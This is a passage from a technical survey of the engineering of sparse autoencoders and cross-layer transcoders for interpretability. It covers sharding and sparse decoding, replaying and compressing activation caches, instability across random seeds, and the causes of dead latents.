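Steps 2 to 5 only need the active latents. Step 6 takes little compute if the gradients are summed over the batch before the multiplication. Step 1 has to stay dense, because the active latents can't be identified until the encoder has computed them all. The speedup can therefore approach but not exceed a factor of six, and in practice the encoder took up much of the remaining compute. The decoder weights also had to be stored transposed, so that each latent's direction was contiguous in memory.

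A CLT can gain more from sparse decoding because its decoders account for most of its arithmetic. In the Llama example, the encoders account for only 2.1 billion of the 20.4 billion multiplications in a dense forward pass. If decoding took almost no computation, the pass would need just over a tenth of the arithmetic.

### What CLT-Forge achieved on one machine

Draye and colleagues trained the Llama CLT on 307 million tokens of web text in 17 hours and 35 minutes, on one machine with eight H100s. That is about 140 GPU-hours, which many university groups could afford. The CLT explained 74.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs. They also trained a CLT for GPT-2 in about five hours on the same hardware. By the formula above, the GPT-2 CLT has 1.7 billion parameters and needs 27 GB, so it would have fit on one GPU.

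Across the two models, the CLTs reach a reported replacement score of about 0.8, in line with earlier implementations. This score measures how much of the input's influence on the model's prediction passes through latents without going through reconstruction errors. The software therefore appears to work, at least at this scale. But 307 million tokens is a short run, less than a tenth of the shortest in Gemma Scope, and a longer one would have taken more training time and storage.

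CLT-Forge's developers describe it as, to their knowledge, the first open implementation that can train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) on a model with a billion parameters. That claim seems too strong. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint account by researchers from five organizations, already included CLT results for a Llama model of that size. Lin's August 2025 announcement of that work, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, linked to both open CLTs and a public training repository. CLT-Forge's contribution is better described as combining feature sharding, sparse decoding, a compressed cache and the later analysis in one package.

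The storage figures are inconsistent too. Draye and colleagues say that compression cut the activation cache for this run from about 20 TB to around 4 TB, a factor of five. But the same paragraph gives the saving as up to 3.6 times, which would leave 5.6 TB, and the README gives a factor of four to eight. The starting figure is also hard to reproduce. Storing the inputs and outputs of 16 MLPs for 307 million tokens, with 2,048 numbers per vector and two bytes per number, would take about 40 TB. Their 20 TB would match one byte per number, before any further compression.

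### Deeper models

The number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers, so moving up from a billion-parameter model makes a CLT much larger. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a width of 4,096. A CLT with 32,768 latents per layer has matrices the same size as those in the Llama example, but 702 of them instead of 152. That makes about 94 billion parameters, which take up 1.5 TB of memory at 16 bytes each.

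In the multi-layer dictionaries of Gemma Scope 2, the size of each batch grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the parameters and dense arithmetic grow with the square of that number. McDougall and colleagues used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels to bring the arithmetic back to roughly linear growth. The growth is roughly linear because the encoders, one per layer, account for most of the remaining arithmetic. The sparse decoding still grows with the square, but from a very small base.

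Sparse kernels don't shrink the parameters, so the team split the decoder weights across many devices and used very little data parallelism, to avoid exchanging gradients. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, they trained crosscoders on four selected layers, which need at most ten decoder matrices no matter how deep the model is.

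They also saved training time by starting from trained single-layer dictionaries, which are easier to train in parallel. Joining these together produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers often have latents for the same concept. To avoid these duplicates, the team went through the layers in order, and each time they picked a latent, they excluded the later-layer latents whose encoders best matched its decoder direction. They started the combined dictionary with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered the target over 50,000 steps.

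As evidence that this works, McDougall and colleagues show that one crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly similar to their starting values throughout training. They conclude that the single-layer latents were already good approximations. Limited training could also explain the similarity. A run from random weights with the same budget would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report one.

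In the most recent advance, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance trained CLTs of the size calculated above on Qwen3-8B and timed them on 128 GPUs. They found that ordinary feature sharding requires a lot of communication between GPUs in a model this deep. For each token, the GPUs have to add up partial outputs that each consist of 36 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 147,000 numbers.

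They kept the encoder split by latent but split the decoder by the model's width. Each GPU then holds a slice of every latent's direction and computes its slice of the output without summing partial results across GPUs. Each GPU needs the list of active latents from the whole dictionary, but there are only 360 per token, so the GPUs exchange those.

The time per step fell from 1.03 seconds to 0.36, a 2.9-times speedup. The new split alone cut nearly half of the original time, with the decoder still using dense multiplication, and the sparse kernel accounted for the rest of the reduction. Communication time fell by 67%, much less than the amount of data exchanged did, so fixed delays or the search for the 360 largest latents probably account for much of what remains.

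The sparsity rule makes this easier. Zhuo and colleagues select the 360 largest latents for each token across all layers, so every exchange has the same size. With JumpReLU the number varies from token to token, so the code has to handle messages of different lengths. JumpReLU also needs a penalty that nobody can set exactly in advance. Their JumpReLU run aimed for 360 active latents and ended with 452. Correcting that means training again, which takes a lot of compute at this size. At the faster speed, the 3.2 billion tokens they used take about 39 hours of step time on 128 GPUs, or some 4,900 GPU-hours. This is about 35 times as much as the CLT-Forge run. They say the compute required kept them from training anything larger.

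### Avoiding the problem

Researchers can avoid most of this engineering if they don't need a separate decoder for every pair of layers. Tigges's library offers tied decoders, in which each source layer uses one decoder for all its targets. In the Llama example, this would leave 32 matrices with 4.3 billion parameters in total. These need 69 GB and could fit on one H100, with little room left for data.

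Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, need the same number of matrices and are even easier to handle because each can train separately. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used transcoders with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B. Each has about 1.1 billion parameters and needs 17 GB. The project had 32 H200 GPUs, but a single transcoder needs only one. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generation model, trained 32 transcoders on one H100. The GPU couldn't hold them all alongside the model, so the study trained at most six at a time, with the same random seed for the data in every run.

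It is hard to say how much researchers lose by doing this. Lindsey and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 with roughly equal numbers of parameters. CLTs generally had a better replacement score at the same sparsity, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. Weight-tied CLTs were no better than ordinary ones. GPT-2 has only 12 layers, and CLTs might have a larger advantage in deeper models, where a concept can spread over more layers. CLTs for those models also take the most resources to train.

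### How far open code goes

Several public libraries now support feature sharding, including CLT-Forge and *Cross-Layer Coding*. The *Language Model SAEs* repository also has tests for CLTs that run across several devices. Gao and colleagues released code in 2024, and CLT-Forge has sparse decoding built in. A researcher with one eight-GPU machine and a model of about a billion parameters no longer has to write code for sharding or sparse decoding.

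For larger models, trained dictionaries are more widely available than proven training code. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists open CLTs for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma 2 2B, and Zhuo and colleagues released the weights of their CLT for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They describe their method in enough detail for an engineer to rebuild it, but that takes more work than installing a library.

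Training gets harder when a dictionary needs more than one machine. Tigges's library supports this, but users must configure the launch on each machine and provide a file system that every machine can reach at the same path. If they stream activations from a server instead, the server's connection may become the bottleneck. The machines must also save their slices to a common place, or the user has to write new code for saving and loading. Most of this depends on the cluster, so a library can't settle it in advance.

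In the CLT-Forge README, Draye and colleagues recommend training on a single machine with several GPUs and announce CLTs for models of up to 8 billion parameters. A CLT like ByteDance's would need 1.5 TB of memory in fp32, or 1.3 TB with two-byte weights, but a machine with eight H100s has 0.64 TB. To train CLTs for 8-billion-parameter models, Draye and colleagues will need much smaller dictionaries, several machines or a different training method. For groups with a single GPU, they are already developing a method that fine-tunes an existing CLT or transcoder through small low-rank updates instead of training all its weights.

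## Experiments on making the activation cache smaller

Groups with one machine can often do without CLTs, but they still need space to store their activations. Two studies from 2026 tested ways to use less space. One stored fewer activations and trained on each many times, and the other stored each activation in fewer bytes. Both report large savings, but they use different measures to evaluate the resulting dictionaries. The first relies on explained variance, which hardly changed in the second study even when many of the latents did.

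### Fewer activations, used many times

*Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, by Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, separates the training budget $N$, which is the number of activations the SAE processes, counting repeats, from $U$, the number of unique activations on disk. The two usually grow together. Using every activation once requires $U = N$, and a team that stores fewer has to make $N/U$ passes over the same data.

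For the main experiment, Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. They combined three budgets (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations) with four dictionary sizes (16k, 32k, 64k and 128k latents) and eight values of $U$, from the whole budget down to 1/128 of it. All the SAEs used BatchTopK with an average of 32 active latents. Within each comparison, the SAEs got the same number of updates, so only the variety of the data differed.

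Very small stores hurt. With a budget of 128 million and 16k latents, explained variance on held-out text was 0.580 with one million unique activations and 0.639 with all 128 million. But the curve soon flattens. The researchers picked the smallest store whose explained variance came within 0.005 of the best run, which at the largest budget gives:

| Latents | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed | Passes | Space at two bytes per number |
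|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 153 GiB |
| 32k | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 305 GiB |
| 64k | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 610 GiB |
| 128k | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.19 TiB |

Storing the full 1.28 billion activations would take 9.54 TiB. Across all budgets, the cache could be 8 to 64 times smaller than the full set. At the largest budget, doubling the dictionary size doubled the number of activations it needed. This pattern did not hold at the 128 million budget, where the three larger dictionaries all needed 16 million activations, probably because they hadn't trained long enough to benefit from more variety.

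Replay can't add concepts that are missing from the store, so at some point it stops helping. If a concept occurs in a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that a store of $U$ activations doesn't contain it is $(1-p)^U$. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens has a 14% chance of being absent from 20 million activations, and a 2% chance of being absent from 40 million. Real tokens come from shared documents and aren't independent, so the true chances of absence are probably higher.

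To predict how much replay is worth, Koriagin and colleagues adapted a formula from research on language models trained on limited text. It converts a replayed store into an equivalent number of fresh activations:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right], \qquad R = \frac{N}{U} - 1$$

$R$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, and $R^*$ sets how fast repeats lose value. The fit gives $R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}$ for a dictionary of $D$ latents. The paper doesn't state units, but the fit matches its measurements when $D$ is in thousands and activations are in millions.

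Take 32k latents, a budget of 1,280 million and a store of 40 million. Then $R^* \approx 16.7$ and $R = 31$, so:

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx 40\left[1 + 16.7\left(1 - e^{-31/16.7}\right)\right] \approx 603 \text{ million}$$

Replay therefore makes the data worth less than half as much as fresh data. This costs little because the curve is already nearly flat. A second fitted formula turns the effective count into explained variance:

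$$\text{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$$

The fitted formula predicts 0.678 with replay and 0.685 with fresh activations throughout. That gap of 0.006 is just above the tolerance, so someone relying on the formula would store 80 million activations, although 40 million were enough in the actual runs. The formula overestimated the required store by one step in six of the twelve combinations of budget and dictionary size. Its typical error over the 96 runs was 0.0048, about the same as the tolerance, so it is useful for planning but too coarse to replace a trial run.

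The flattening also appeared at layers 5 and 25, on three sizes of Qwen3, and with TopK and JumpReLU. The size of the saving is less certain. At a budget of 640 million, tightening the tolerance from 0.005 to 0.0025 doubled the required store for three of the four dictionary sizes. With the same 32k dictionary, web text and Python code each needed 40 million activations, while mathematical text needed 80 million. Each configuration had only one training run, so there is no estimate of how much these thresholds depend on chance.

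Replay also saves compute, because the language model only has to run once on the stored tokens. According to OpenMOSS's *train saes*, a documentation page for an open SAE library, generating activations takes most of the training time. If it took 80% of the time, 32 passes over one store would speed up the whole job by a factor of about 4.4. Koriagin and colleagues give the formula behind this estimate but didn't time any runs.

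Streaming activations without replay saves disk space, but the language model still has to run for the entire training budget. In the common design that *Breaking the Block* (2025) describes, the pipeline trains on half of a shuffled buffer, replaces that half with new activations and repeats.

### A new seed gives a different dictionary

Explained variance can't show whether two dictionaries contain the same latents, and often they don't, even when nothing about the data has changed.

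Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. On an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M, two SAEs with 32,768 latents shared 42% of them. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131k latents shared 30%.

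Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, so a single run can miss concepts that another run finds. For example, one SAE had a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but its assigned partner in another SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

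Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima in the loss. Longer training raised the share of common latents, while larger dictionaries and more active latents per token lowered it. SAEs with a ReLU and an $L_1$ penalty had more latents in common than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each latent reappeared across 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different starting weights. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable group, but it still made up about 8% of the dictionary after 10 billion tokens. Two of the paper's authors, Balagansky and Gavrilov, also worked on the replay study.

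The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and mostly on surface details such as punctuation or parts of words. Removing them hardly changed explained variance. But they weren't random, since the unstable latents of one run together covered nearly the same region of activation space as those of another, much as two different sets of axes can describe every location on the same map. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data, though they don't claim it accounts for every unstable latent.

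*Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, and *Beyond SAEs* (2026) adds a sparse-coding step for each sample. Both report more consistent dictionaries. Returning to the older $L_1$ design also improves consistency, but it explained less variance than TopK at similar sparsity in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison (0.833 against 0.892).

Papers measure agreement differently, so their results are hard to compare, and a figure like "30% shared" is hard to interpret without its definition. *Aligned Training* averages each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the share of latents with a match, after excluding those whose own encoder and decoder directions barely align.

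### Fewer bytes per activation

Seed instability complicates any test of compression. If an SAE trained on a compressed cache has different latents, the compression may have damaged the data, or training may have reached a different solution, as it can when the seed changes. *How Small Can We Go?* (Yeung, 2026) therefore measures how much a new seed changes the SAE and compares the effect of compression with that.

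Yeung stored layer 6 activations from GPT-2 small for 20 million tokens in fp32 and made every compressed version from this cache. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, used TopK to keep 32 active per token, and trained for 8,000 steps. Two SAEs with the same seed saw the same tokens in the same order. A latent counted as kept if its activations on held-out text had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some latent in the other SAE. The count included only latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, which made up about 40% of the dictionary.

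Retraining with the same seed on identical bytes reproduced the SAE exactly, so any difference between two runs with the same seed comes from the change to the cache. Retraining on the uncompressed cache with a new seed kept only 23.0% of latents, so a compressed cache that keeps more than that changes the dictionary less than a new seed does.

| Cache | Bytes per token | Latents kept | Variance left unexplained |
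|---|---|---|---|
| fp16 | 1,536 | 60.6% | 0.1355 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 46.6% | 0.1356 |
| 4-bit, standardized and rotated | 388 | 37.7% | 0.1359 |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 15.6% | 0.1968 |
| Reduced to 256 dimensions (PCA) | 512 | 7.8% | 0.3640 |
| fp32 with a new seed | 3,072 | 23.0% | 0.1355 |

The simple 4-bit format fails because a few channels (coordinates of the activation) have much larger values than the rest. The format has whole-number levels from −7 to 7, scaled so that the largest value in the vector gets the highest level. If that value is 70, the levels are 10 apart, and every value between −5 and 5 is rounded to zero, which can be most of the vector.

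Standardizing fixes most of the problem. Before rounding, the software subtracts each channel's average and divides by its usual spread, so that no channel dominates the scale. Standardizing raised the share of latents kept to 38.0%, and the cache takes the same space. The rotation in the table, which mixes the channels after standardizing, made no detectable difference. The gap was wider on the larger Pythia-1.4B, where at one layer the simple format kept 0.8% of latents, compared with 26.1% with standardizing and rotation and 18.4% with a new seed.

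Training on the fp16 cache lost 39% of latents, although rounding to 16 bits changes the activations by only about 0.02%. Yeung therefore tried a much smaller change, moving a millionth of the values in the cache by the smallest step fp32 allows, and this kept only 70.5% of latents. The second change is a hundred million times smaller than the first but has three quarters of its effect. Nearly any change to the data can send training to a different solution, so it would be wrong to say that fp16 itself destroys 39% of a dictionary.

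Timing seems to matter more than size for changes this small. A relative change of one part in ten million left 64.7% of latents in place when made to the first batch alone, compared with 99.9% when made at step 4,000. Most latents in that run had apparently settled by the halfway point, but Yeung tested only one seed.

The comparison is more useful when limited to the 774 latents that appeared under all three seeds. The fp16 cache kept 95.7% of these, the standardized and rotated 4-bit cache kept 88.8%, and the simple 4-bit cache kept 58.9%. Good compression mainly affects latents that a new seed would also have replaced.

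Longer training didn't fix the simple 4-bit cache. With ten times the training, agreement between seeds rose from 23.0% to 42.3%, but the 4-bit cache stayed at about 16%.

Running GPT-2 itself in bf16 more than doubled the speed of producing activations, but over three seeds the resulting SAEs kept 49.7–51.2% of latents, compared with 51.6–53.8% when storing fp32 activations in a standardized and rotated 8-bit format. OpenMOSS strongly recommends half precision for this step. The speed is probably worth it, since the difference was within the noise in a single comparison with three times as much training. Storing activations computed in bf16 as fp32 doubles the space they take without adding precision.

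### What explained variance leaves out

Yeung's table shows a limitation of the replay study's reliance on explained variance. Going from fp16 to the usable 4-bit formats reduced the share of latents kept from about 61% to 38%, but raised unexplained variance by less than 0.001, well within the 0.005 tolerance Koriagin and colleagues used to choose their stores. Changing the seed also replaces most of the latents without noticeably changing the reconstruction. Explained variance can therefore show that a replayed store still supports a dictionary that reconstructs activations well, but not that training on it produces the same dictionary as training on fresh data.

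This matters less to someone who wants one reasonable dictionary, since they already accept whatever the seed gives and replay may do no worse. But someone comparing latents between training settings needs to know that differences come from the setting. A small store could also lack a rare concept. Every SAE trained on it would then lack that concept too, and averaging over seeds wouldn't fix this. Losing a few rare latents lowers explained variance only slightly.

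Koriagin and colleagues also looked beyond reconstruction by running SAEBench on 24 of their SAEs, covering three dictionary sizes and all eight stores at the 640-million budget. None of the scores dropped sharply at the store sizes they recommend. Scores for automatic explanations stayed high, although the two larger dictionaries needed 160 million activations to approach their best score, two to four times the recommended amount. Sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a known concept, hardly changed. Feature absorption got worse with more unique activations for the 32k and 64k dictionaries.

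These checks make it unlikely that replay ruins a dictionary, but they're weaker evidence that it has no effect on the latents. Chanin's audit found that most SAEBench metrics can't distinguish similar SAEs, so a flat curve may mean only that the metric is insensitive. High explanation scores are also a poor safeguard, because Gerasimov and colleagues got them even from SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. The abstract of *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* on the ICML conference page says that replay preserves "both reconstruction and interpretability performance". The full paper is more careful and recommends evaluating reconstruction and the separation of concepts independently.

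Yeung compared latents directly in a small test at three times the basic training budget. Some SAEs trained once on 98.5 million fresh activations, and others trained about five times on the original 20 million. Agreement between seeds was 33.4% with fresh activations and 33.3% with repeated ones. This rules out the possibility that seeds agree more after long training only because they have memorized the same small corpus.

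Yeung's comparison of SAEs trained on re-read text with SAEs trained on fresh text is more relevant to replay. They agreed on 32.8% of latents when their seeds differed, almost as many as two fresh-text SAEs with different seeds, and on 84–86% when they shared a seed. The same-seed figure probably overstates how closely replay matches training on fresh text, because both kinds of run used identical data for the first fifth of training, when many latents may already have settled.

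So mild replay seems safe for common latents, but five passes with 12,288 latents is far from 32 passes with 32k latents or eight passes with 128k. Yeung's count also leaves out latents that activate on less than 0.1% of tokens, and these rare latents are the most at risk. In the 128k dictionaries, 32 latents are active per token, so the average latent activates on only about 0.024% of tokens, and the count would leave out most of the dictionary.

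Neither study compared several seeds trained on fresh data with several trained on a replayed store of the recommended size to see whether their latents, including the rare ones, differ. With three seeds of each, this would take six runs. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* doesn't come with complete training code, which makes the experiment harder for others to run.

Explained variance can be misleading even as a measure of reconstruction. In some models, a few tokens have such large activations that one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. In such cases, a tolerance of 0.005 in explained variance is useless for choosing an activation store, because a dictionary that reconstructed only the dominant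 direction would pass.

This probably has little effect on Koriagin and colleagues' main results. They scaled every activation to the same length before training, and their best explained variance was 0.72, which would be unlikely if one easy direction dominated the score. Teams that use the same rule without the scaling could get misleading results.

### What a default can settle

A library can safely build in several of these findings. It can store activations at the precision in which the language model computed them, whereas SAELens, a popular library, uses fp32 by default. If it offers a 4-bit format, it can offer only the version that standardizes each channel. It shouldn't offer PCA for compressing training caches. It can also run the two checks that Yeung repeated after every change to the pipeline. Comparing a cache with itself should give a perfect match, and shifting one copy by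 a single token should make the match collapse.

Compression causes fewer problems for users who only want to run a finished SAE over stored activations. Yeung passed compressed activations through an SAE trained on the originals. With fp16, the latents' values had an average correlation of 0.99997 with those from the original activations. Several smaller formats also kept at least 99.9% of latents above a correlation of 0.9. Passing this test does not show that a format is suitable for training, because formats that passed it kept as little as 38% of latents after retraining.

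Compressing the cache saved disk space but had little other benefit. A standardized 4-bit cache held almost four times as much text as an fp16 cache of the same size, but SAEs trained from the two caches agreed equally well with SAEs trained on fresh fp32 activations. On an A100, training from the 4-bit cache was at most 1.09 times as fast as training from fp32, and it was slower when the CPU did the decompression.

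Storing fewer activations and using fewer bits for each could multiply the savings. For the 32k dictionary on Llama, 40 million activations at four bits would take about 82 GB, compared with 10.5 TB for the full budget at 16 bits. Yeung combined the two methods on GPT-2, making five passes over a standardized 4-bit cache, and kept 38.7% of latents against a floor of 33.3%. No such test exists for an 8-billion-parameter model or for 32 passes.

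The evidence also has larger gaps. Yeung tested only two small models and the residual stream, and trained each SAE on at most 328 million tokens, counting repeats, while Gemma Scope used at least 4 billion. Yeung could rank the usable formats only for TopK. With JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, they kept 25–26% of latents, too close to the floor of about 24% to rank. Neither study covers transcoders or CLTs, although CLT-Forge already compresses its cache to eight bits.

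Someone therefore still has to calibrate the cache for each new model. Choosing how many activations to store takes a few trial runs with stores of different sizes, using the intended kind of text and a tolerance that suits the purpose. Calibrating compression with Yeung's procedure takes four training runs and two evaluation passes per site. The procedure is mostly scripted, and Yeung used Anthropic's Claude to write code and carry out experiments, so a coding agent could probably run much of it.

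Calibrating every site is impractical for a large release. Gemma Scope covers 126 sites on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which would need 504 extra training runs. The floor differed even between two layers of Pythia (15.7% and 18.4%), and it changes with sparsity and training length, so results from a few sites may not apply to the rest. A researcher who tests only a few has to decide which sites are representative and how much change in the latents is acceptable for the project.

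## Experiments on dead latents

An SAE can leave part of its dictionary unused even when its activation cache is good. Some latents die during training, and others are dead from the start. Older remedies are meant to revive dead latents, while those in two papers from May 2026 are meant to keep latents from dying.

### How a latent dies

A latent's pre-activation is the number that the encoder computes for it before the sparsity rule applies. With $w_i$ for a latent's encoder row, $d_i$ for its decoder column and $f_i$ for its value after the sparsity rule, the gradients of the reconstruction error are

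$$\frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\partial d_i} = -2 f_i\,(x-\hat{x}), \qquad \frac{\partial \|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} -2\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})\big)\,x & \text{if } f_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If $f_i$ is zero on every token, both gradients are zero and the latent's weights don't change. In a TopK SAE, this happens when the pre-activation is always negative, or when it is sometimes positive but never among the $k$ largest. The latent can then revive only if other parameters change, for example if a bias shifts or the pre-activations that exceed its own shrink.

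The number of tokens researchers check matters most for rare latents. A latent that activates on one token in 100,000 has a 37% chance of looking dead over 100,000 tokens, and practically no chance over 10 million. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) counts over 100,000 examples and shows that its death rates level off by then. That is enough for the paper's dictionaries, where 64 of 8,192 latents are active at a time and the average latent activates on 0.8% of tokens. It would be too few for Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, whose average latent activates less than once in 100,000 tokens.

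Most remedies also use a window during training to decide which latents to treat. If the window is too short, they may overwrite working latents that rarely fire.

In Anthropic's three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries from 2024, the share of dead latents rose with dictionary size. Over 10 million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that roughly 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest dictionary had eight times as many latents as the middle one but only about four times as many living ones (11.7 million against 2.7 million).

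### Resampling, ghost gradients and OpenAI's recipe

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) used resampling, in which the trainer periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards what the SAE reconstructs badly. Engineers have to choose when and how often to resample, as well as the window. Gao and colleagues compared TopK with older SAE designs on GPT-2. They resampled the older designs four times per run and tried intervals of 12,500 and 25,000 steps. For the same comparison on GPT-4, they dropped resampling and raised the sparsity penalty gradually over 5% of training. Few latents died in either case.

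Ghost gradients, which Anthropic proposed in January 2024, don't need a resampling schedule. The trainer computes an extra reconstruction from the dead latents alone and sends a gradient back through it. The size of this gradient depends on the exponential of the pre-activation, which is never zero, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient.

OpenAI's auxiliary loss, called AuxK, also trains dead latents on what the living ones miss. The trainer takes the $k_{\text{aux}}$ dead latents with the largest pre-activations, sets the others to zero and uses the resulting vector $z$ to predict the reconstruction error:

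$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$$

Besides the counting window, the extra loss adds two settings, $k_{\text{aux}}$ and $\alpha$. Gao and colleagues typically set $k_{\text{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the activation's width (512 for GPT-2) and $\alpha$ to 1/32, and found that training isn't very sensitive to either. The loss adds about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder's output.

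Gao and colleagues combined their auxiliary loss with a change that needs no extra setting. At the start of training, each latent's encoder row points in the same direction as its decoder column, so the latent detects the direction it writes. Training can then change the two separately. Gao and colleagues credit most of the reduction in dead latents to the two methods together. Their 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 ended with 7% of its latents dead, or more than a million. They also report up to 90% dead without any remedy, but that figure comes from a 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2, so the two figures aren't a before-and-after comparison.

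A less discussed part of the recipe was the starting value of the bias that the SAE subtracted from each activation before encoding it. Gao and colleagues initially set this bias to the geometric median of a sample of activations, the point with the smallest total distance to them. They took this step from Anthropic's 2023 work and didn't test its effect on dead latents. Later Anthropic releases left it out.

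### Latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues found that this starting value can decide whether most of a dictionary works. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on models of text, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. (In a separate AlphaFold3 run that they describe in an appendix, 98% stayed dead, so the exact figure depends on the set-up.)

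They had expected unusual activations to disturb training gradually. Instead, most of the latents that ended up dead were dead before the first update. In the affected models, a few channels of the activation have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. To measure this, Simon and colleagues compare the length of the vector of channel means, $\mu$, with the length of the vector of channel standard deviations, $\sigma$:

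$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

Suppose an activation has 100 channels. One is 200 on every token, and the other 99 vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so $\gamma$ is about 20. Each encoder row starts as a random unit vector, so a typical weight is about 0.1 in size, and all biases start at zero.

- A latent with weight −0.1 on the constant channel gets −20 from it on every token. The other channels together add a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, so the pre-activation never gets near zero.
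- A latent with weight +0.1 gets +20 on every token, so it is always positive, whatever the text.
- A latent with weight +0.005 gets +1. Its pre-activation can fall on either side of zero, depending on the token.

Over 100,000 tokens, the largest random amount is typically about 4.3. The 42% of latents whose weight on the constant channel is below about −0.02 therefore never become positive. Another 42% are always positive, which leaves about 17% that respond to the text. Subtracting the mean turns the constant 200 into zero, which removes the fixed shift and makes every latent's pre-activation depend on the token again.

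The general formula, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $C \approx 4.26$ for 100,000 examples, is

$$P(\text{never positive}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

TopK leaves more latents dead because a latent's pre-activation must be among the $k$ largest as well as above zero. With 64 of $n = 8{,}192$ latents active, $t_k$ is 2.42, and about 99% of latents in the example would never be selected. The same few latents, those with the largest weights on the constant channel, would be selected on nearly every token. For AlphaFold3, where $\gamma$ is about 15, the formula predicts that 98% of latents are dead at the start, and Simon and colleagues measured about the same share.

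Changing the counting window hardly affects this kind of death. In the example, going from 10,000 to a million tokens would lower the share of latents that never become positive only from 43% to 41%. A latent that activates only rarely would show up in the longer count.

Across 454 model-layer combinations, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never made the top $k$ at initialization, and 0.82 with the share that never became positive. This is strong evidence for a formula with no fitted constants, especially as latent death also followed $\gamma$ in artificial data where the researchers set $\gamma$ directly. But the 454 cases come from only 19 models, and neighbouring layers of one model are not independent tests. Only 87 cases come from language models, all of which are small by current standards.

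### Why training is slow to repair the damage

The SAE's bias can learn to subtract the mean, so training should eventually revive these latents. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, Simon and colleagues found that latents that had only lost the competition revived within about 200,000 steps, as the competing latents weakened. Latents with negative pre-activations took much longer, and some were still dead after 2 million steps. When the researchers froze the bias, these latents never revived. When $\gamma$ was 30 or more, 75–90% of all latents were still dead after 2 million steps.

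The bias learns slowly because its effect doesn't grow with the input. The constant channel multiplies any change to an encoder weight by a large value, but the bias has to move all the way to the mean in small steps. Living latents therefore learn the constant part first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the bias towards the mean. In runs on three real models, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance after 100,000 steps.

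OpenAI's auxiliary loss can't replace the missing shift because it also passes dead latents through a ReLU, so those with negative pre-activations get no gradient from it. It does help at moderate $\gamma$, where it keeps other latents from falling below zero as the rankings change. Ghost gradients do reach latents with negative pre-activations, but Simon and colleagues suspect the signal is too weak. At a pre-activation of −20, for instance, the exponential is about two billionths.

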